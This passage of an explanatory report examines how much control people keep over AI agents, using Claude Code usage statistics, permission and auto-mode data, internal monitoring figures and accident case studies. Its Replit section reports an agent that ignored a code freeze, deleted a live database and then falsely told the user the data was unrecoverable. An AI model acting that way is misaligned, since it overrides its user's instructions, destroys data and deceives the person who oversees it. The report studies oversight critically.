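Claude also took more actions per prompt for people who knew the subject well, about 12 for experts and five for novices. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as a failed test, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in success backed by firm evidence, compared with 4% of novices'. This recovery rate is closer to a measure of effective control than a count of decisions is, because it reflects what people achieve after something goes wrong. But a model rated people's expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the person corrected Claude or Claude corrected the person, so a session that recovered well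 may have made its user look more expert.

### How a model's labels can mislead

Anthropic compared some of the labels with automatic logs. More than 90% of the sessions the model labelled as writing or changing code contained code changes. This supports the labels for types of work, but the logs don't record who made a decision. Anthropic also found that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, although two models can share a mistake. It warns that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct.

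It can be hard to tell who made a decision. Suppose a session contains ten planning decisions and the classifier credits seven to the developer. In three of those seven, Claude wrote a list of options and the developer picked one. If the classifier had credited these three to Claude, the developer's share would have been 40% instead of 70%. Such choices are common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that the most common reason Claude Code stopped by itself was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%).

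A simple share also gives every decision the same weight. Claude's choice to store customers' card numbers without encryption counts as one execution decision, and so does its choice of which file to edit first. The 20% of execution decisions that people made may have included the most important ones or none of them.

Some decisions never appear in a transcript. A developer may have settled the plan with colleagues before opening Claude Code, which would make the person's share of the decisions look too low. The classifier also has no decision to attribute when Claude never raises an option, such as refunding customers whom the shop has already charged twice.

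The February study gives some reason to think that the 70% is too high. When Anthropic checked a different set of Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved in an action, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The decision classifier may make the same mistake. The June analysis also left out sessions that ran without a person typing prompts, which account for a substantial share of Claude Code's activity.

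According to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026), three independent groups, including laboratories at Stanford and Oxford, examined roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of them. People may still have made most of the planning decisions. For example, a shop owner could have Claude draft a supplier contract, which is a consequential task, and still decide every term.

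### More auto-approval and more interruptions

In the February study, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, meaning they approved no actions by hand, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

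Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people supervise Claude. On this reading, new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run routine commands without checking each one and step in when something goes wrong.

The same figures could mean that people supervise less. Suppose three actions in each turn need approval and a new user rejects 3% of them. Over 100 turns, that user rejects nine actions and interrupts five times, intervening 14 times in total. An experienced user who approves everything automatically and interrupts nine times intervenes less often, even though the interruption rate is almost twice as high. The number of approvals per turn is invented, but the example shows why we can't tell from interruptions alone whether people supervise more or less.

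Many interruptions are not evidence that the user caught a mistake. By Claude's own classification, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had enough help to carry on alone in 7%. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

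The trends also may not show individuals changing their habits. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. The default at the time also encouraged beginners to approve actions by hand, and some may have taken a while to find the auto-approval setting.

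Anthropic's usage records for its own staff favour the more optimistic reading. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. So people can intervene less while results improve, but a rising success rate doesn't show whether staff noticed the remaining failures.

An interruption also comes after the agent has started to act. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. A developer who checks the screen every ten minutes could redirect a long piece of writing in time, but probably couldn't stop the agent from deleting a database.

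The study also covered agents that other companies had built on Claude. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none. But a person may also review an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't observe. Only 0.8% of all the actions appeared to be irreversible, which limits the harm from most lapses in supervision, though a rare lapse could still cause serious harm.

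### What a 97% approval rate can show

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and concluded that many of them were probably clicking through by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate can't prove it, because a developer who reads every prompt and one who barely looks could both reject 30 out of 1,000.

| Developer | Bad actions proposed | Bad actions rejected | Sound actions rejected |
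|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Rejects prompts at random | 30 | 1 | 29 |
| Reads every prompt and is fussy about style | 5 | 5 | 25 |

All three have an approval rate of 97%. If an agent proposed one bad action in 1,000, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of its prompts. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of inattention than these rates, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

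Anthropic takes the 39% rejection rate for plans as a sign that users examine plans more closely, but users can also reject a plan to ask for something extra. For example, a developer might reject a sound plan for fixing a double delivery charge because it doesn't include an apology to the customers. The developer would then be exercising control over the work without having caught an error.

The 97% approval rate also leaves out actions that never triggered a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About half of active terminal users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and 62% of users had either used the bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. These exemptions can raise or lower the approval rate. If people exempt routine commands, the remaining prompts should involve riskier actions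 and deserve more rejections. If the people who dislike prompts exempt nearly everything, the remaining prompts go mostly to more careful users.

Some of the exemptions were much broader than they looked. For example, a rule that allows any Python program lets the agent do almost anything it could do with unrestricted commands, because it can write a program for it. A developer who wrote such a rule to avoid approving tests may not have realised how much authority it gave the agent.

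### The change of default

By default, Claude Code originally asked before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, which uses an automated check. People who had already chosen another default could keep it. In late October, Anthropic said it would extend the new default to most of its Claude apps on those plans.

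Anthropic supported the change with records of real use as well as the tester experiment. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison usefully measures harm rather than clicks, but it is weakened by reporting both percentages as shares of flagged sessions. Ten harmful sessions would be 6.3% of 159 flagged sessions but 2.4% of 417. The same number of harmful sessions could therefore produce this gap if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode. Users also chose their own modes, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

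Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but points out that its check still misses some dangerous commands. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to change the default, since it reports that teams that adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes.

The new default makes later usage records harder to interpret. Before August, beginners in auto mode had usually chosen it, but afterwards they might never have considered whether to use it. A rise in the share of sessions without human approval would therefore no longer show growing trust, because it could simply reflect Anthropic's choice of default.

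### Research work led by Claude

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its own research and development Claude leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes this as one of three measures that would let the public follow AI development inside the leading companies. The other two measure how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power.

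Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The estimate uses six levels from the research group Epoch AI, which run from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task at the second-highest level, where it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but didn't do any of the measured work with full autonomy.

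To make the estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 378 types. Claude investigated how staff did each type of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels. The method has the same weakness as the decision labels, because an Anthropic model judges the work of Anthropic's models. The 26% would be too low if the model overestimated human involvement, and too high if it accepted an agent's account of its own work without checking it.

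The share of tasks led by Claude may have grown far more than its actual contribution, because many types of task could have been just short of the line between "collaborates" and "leads" in February and crossed it by August. Leading a task also doesn't include choosing it. A researcher who tells Claude to test a new training method has made the main planning decision, even if Claude designs and runs every experiment.

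The definition says that people supervise but doesn't say how closely. In August, agents made more than a billion decisions, and one of the company's automated monitoring systems blocked about one in 47,000 before it took effect. IT之家 reports that another system reviewed completed work and marked about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reached a human reviewer. These figures don't include checks by the employees who assigned the tasks, who may have reviewed much more of the work themselves.

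Outsiders can check Anthropic's account only to a limited extent. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to the company for its study of how much AI speeds up research there, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

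### Code review after a doubling of output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses company records to examine what happened to human review when output grew. It covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company that buys AI tools rather than selling them, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave staff a year to double the number of *pull requests* each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague traditionally reviews before it goes in. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

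Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company also had more developers by then, so the total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review on average.

| Pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
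| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

The totals behind these percentages suggest that careful review failed to keep up with output, rather than that reviewers became lazier. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the company had about 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment therefore rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 100. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

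An approval without a comment doesn't prove that the reviewer didn't read the code, since good code may need no comment. He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month. Those that the company attributed to AI were as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. Reviewers apparently didn't check code less carefully because AI had written it.

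Code quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers made up for the missing human ones, or perhaps the human reviews that disappeared had caught few bugs. But these measures miss security holes, faults nobody has found yet, and code that becomes hard to maintain. He and colleagues therefore conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. They studied one company with unlimited AI budgets, so the results may differ elsewhere.

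Human review shrank as a share of the work because the company had a target for output but none for review. Its managers never had to announce that people would lose authority over the code. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically. Other companies have deliberately gone further. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of the code.

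### How much control workers want

Usage records show what people did with the tools and rules they had, which may differ from what they wanted. From January to May 2025, Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks they did on a computer. For each task, workers first considered how much they enjoyed it and whether they feared for their jobs. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI to do the task if it could do it completely.

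The average rating was above 3, the midpoint, for 46.1% of tasks. Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6.2% averaged 2 or less. Some of the averages near 3 may reflect disagreement, because a task that half of the workers rate 1 and half rate 5 also averages 3. When workers were open to automating a task, their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work (69%).

Workers also placed each task on the Human Agency Scale. Equal partnership was the most common answer in 45.2% of occupations, and workers generally wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. In recorded interviews, 28% of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their daily work. Of these, 45% doubted that it was accurate or reliable enough, 23% feared losing their jobs, and 16% disliked its lack of human qualities, including some who wanted to keep creative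 control or the power to decide.

The coding records look roughly like a partnership, with people making most of the plans and Claude carrying them out. But the records can't show that workers got what they wanted. Most Claude Code users do software work, and many of them chose the tool, while the survey covered occupations from credit analysis to the arts. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude chatbot use around the start of 2025. Workers who distrusted the AI of early 2025 might also give different answers about a more reliable agent.

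A single level can't express the division of labour in the coding sessions either. A developer who wants to share every decision might choose "equal partnership", but so might one who wants to make every planning decision and no execution decisions, because no other option is closer. They would need different software, since the first would want the agent to keep asking questions and the second would want to edit a plan and then leave the agent alone. Separate survey questions about setting the goal, choosing the method and checking the result would distinguish them.

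## Accident investigations

Accident investigators can often use recorders, cameras and radar logs to reconstruct what a person knew when a machine went wrong and whether there was time to act. Usage records seldom show either. In four incidents between 2002 and 2025, a missile crew, an airline crew, a test driver and a software user all had authority over what the machine did, but their chances of preventing the harm ranged from fairly good to none.

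### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The Patriot's radar detects and classifies objects automatically, and its operators are supposed to add information from other sources. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes for the decision to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, which is level 5 on the 2000 version of the ten-level scale. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is level 6. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

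The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile heading straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without a cockpit warning. The battery lacked the codes for a second type of query, and its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew therefore had the authority to decide but almost no way to check the computer's classification in the time available.

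After this shootdown, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that somebody would check again before the system could fire. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the officer had in effect approved a launch without knowing it, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, and its own seeker locked on to the F/A-18.

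*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew who shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The British inquiry blamed a combination of faults, including overly broad criteria for classifying missiles and training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft "have atrophied". This is some evidence for Bainbridge's point about fading skills, which short simulator experiments can hardly test.

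The crews' trust in the system was easier to justify by its mistakes per flight than by its mistakes per firing. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Two shootdowns amount to about one mistake per 20,000 flights. But an operator deciding whether to fire needs to know the share of firings that were mistakes. That share was 18%, since the shootdowns were two of the 11 occasions on which US Patriot units fired, as Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*.

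Requiring approval from outside the battery might have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. The Air Force began requiring such approval after the second shootdown, but the Patriots didn't fire again in that war, so nobody learned how well it worked. Hawley warns that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for it. The best level of automation therefore depends on the target, and Directive 3000.09 makes a similar allowance for defences against sudden attacks. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, supported by changes to software, displays and training. Without adequate training, a crew with a veto still leaves the Patriot, in Hawley's words, "a de facto fully automated system".

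### Two instructions over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at about 36,000 feet under a controller in Zurich. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects other aircraft through their transponders, predicts possible collisions, and tells the pilots to climb or descend. The systems on two aircraft coordinate to give opposite instructions.

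TCAS automatically gathers and analyzes information and recommends one action, which the pilots carry out. That is level 4 for selecting the action, but the pilots were not supposed to weigh the recommendation as they might other advice. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, the German investigators wrote that the system allows only one procedure, "to follow the generated RA" (its instruction to climb or descend).

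The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau, gives the sequence to the second.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, just as the Tupolev's crew begin their descent |
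| 33 | A pilot in the Tupolev points out the instruction to climb, and the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew tell the controller that they are descending on TCAS advice |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

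According to the BFU, the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew flew against the TCAS instruction. It also found deeper, organisational causes. The company that ran Swiss air traffic control had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested, and the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

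For example, an official German notice told pilots never to manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction, but added that the system did not change the responsibilities of pilots and controllers. Boeing's training manual said only that flying against the instruction was "not recommended". The airline's documents named the pilot in the left seat as the Tupolev's commander, while the aviation ministry's named the instructor beside him. The pilot who pointed out the instruction to climb had no official duties on that flight.

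By the time of the collision, the Boeing had descended about 1,100 feet. If the Tupolev had stayed level while the Boeing descended, they would have passed roughly that far apart, so overriding TCAS was worse than doing nothing. But the controller's instruction would also have separated the aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level. Either the controller or TCAS alone could probably have prevented the collision. The danger came from both giving instructions without a clear rule about which took priority.

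International rules later made it explicit that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. Giving TCAS priority makes sense because it coordinates both aircraft, while the Zurich controller was instructing only one of them. The rule wouldn't suit every machine, and even TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder. The controller also needed to know about the TCAS instructions, which he could learn only if the pilots had time to radio him.

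### The test car in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's experimental system gathered and analysed information, chose each manoeuvre and carried it out without approval, so it worked at about level 7. A single operator had to watch the road and take over if necessary, much like the driver of an SAE Level 2 car.

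*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash. The division of authority between the system and its operator changed in an emergency. If avoiding a crash required hard braking, the system held back for one second, partly to check for a false alarm and partly to let the operator take over, but it did not alert the operator when this second began. If it could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits after that second, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though harder braking could have reduced the impact.

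| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian but the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The system switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert |
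| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. She had been streaming a television show and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. The NTSB also named Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing causes. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier, and rarely checked video from the cameras facing the remaining operator.

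In the Uber crash, giving the machine more authority might have saved the pedestrian's life. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results may be too favourable. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking on, stopped suppressing its own system's braking, brought back the second operator and installed cameras that sent an alert when the driver looked away.

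An earlier moment in the same trip suggests that a prompt alert could also have helped. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. A warning when the radar first detected something would have given her more than three seconds. But alerts for every uncertain object might have been so frequent that operators ignored them.

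### An AI agent and a live database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent. The agent read the code, diagnosed problems, chose changes and carried them out. It could also run commands on the live database without approval, which put it at level 7 for selecting an action. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without permission. This should have lowered it to level 5, but nothing outside the model enforced the instruction.

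The agent ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin learned of it only afterwards, so he had no chance to object. The agent then told him, falsely, that he couldn't restore the data. Believing this could have kept him from trying, but he rolled the database back and recovered the data.

No official body investigated. The account is based on Lemkin's public posts, which included screenshots of the conversation, and on the response of Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who called the deletion unacceptable. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked". This statement is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how it chose the command.

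A permission prompt would have given Lemkin a chance to refuse, but only if he had noticed the danger, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. Replit announced that it would keep the development database separate from the live one, a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone noticing the danger. It also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change any code. Separating the databases limits the damage the agent can do during development, but someone must still decide when changes should reach the live application.

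### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a failure in a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

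The F/A-18 case fits this description fairly well. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unwarranted because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. In his 2007 report, he traces the shootdowns to decisions that software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Operational tests had already shown that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the operators' training had not covered this.

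The Tempe crash is harder to classify. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case resembles a crumple zone in who was punished, but the operator's own failure was avoidable. She had a clear duty, knew that Uber banned phone use, and would probably have had enough time to respond if she had been watching.

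Her responsibility doesn't reduce Uber's by the same amount. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company's occasional video checks caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Uber therefore had good reason to expect some operators to stop watching, but it still removed the second person. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and criticised both the operator and the company.

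A fair test is whether a properly trained and attentive person could have prevented the harm with the information and time available. The Tempe operator probably could have. The crew who shot down the Tornado could have waited longer, but their training and screen gave them reasons to fire. Lemkin could not have stopped a command he hadn't seen, although he could have chosen not to connect the agent to valuable data.

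Blame doesn't always fall only on the person closest to the accident. After Überlingen, a man who had lost his family in the collision killed the controller, but a Swiss court later convicted four other employees of the air traffic control company. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the company was the most widely criticised party in the official report. Official investigators may therefore spread responsibility more widely than courts and the public do, partly because their task is to prevent future accidents.

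### What accident reports leave out

Investigators study cases in which something went badly wrong, so their reports can't show how often human control works. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, but not the times an operator braked and no crash followed. In one of the 37, an operator swerved to avoid an oncoming car and hit a parked one, possibly preventing a worse crash. If the operator had missed both cars, the incident probably wouldn't have been listed.

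Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Readers of the Überlingen transcript know that "climb" was the right instruction. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds to choose between a machine and a controller who sounded certain, and the controller had also told them that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left. Hawley makes the same objection to the Army board, which already knew that there was no ballistic missile when it judged that the officer had enough evidence to abort the interceptor.

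Estimates of how another arrangement would have performed share this weakness. Investigators can simulate stronger braking in the Tempe crash, but the same change might cause false alarms and rear-end collisions on other trips. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it stopped suppressing braking, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash.
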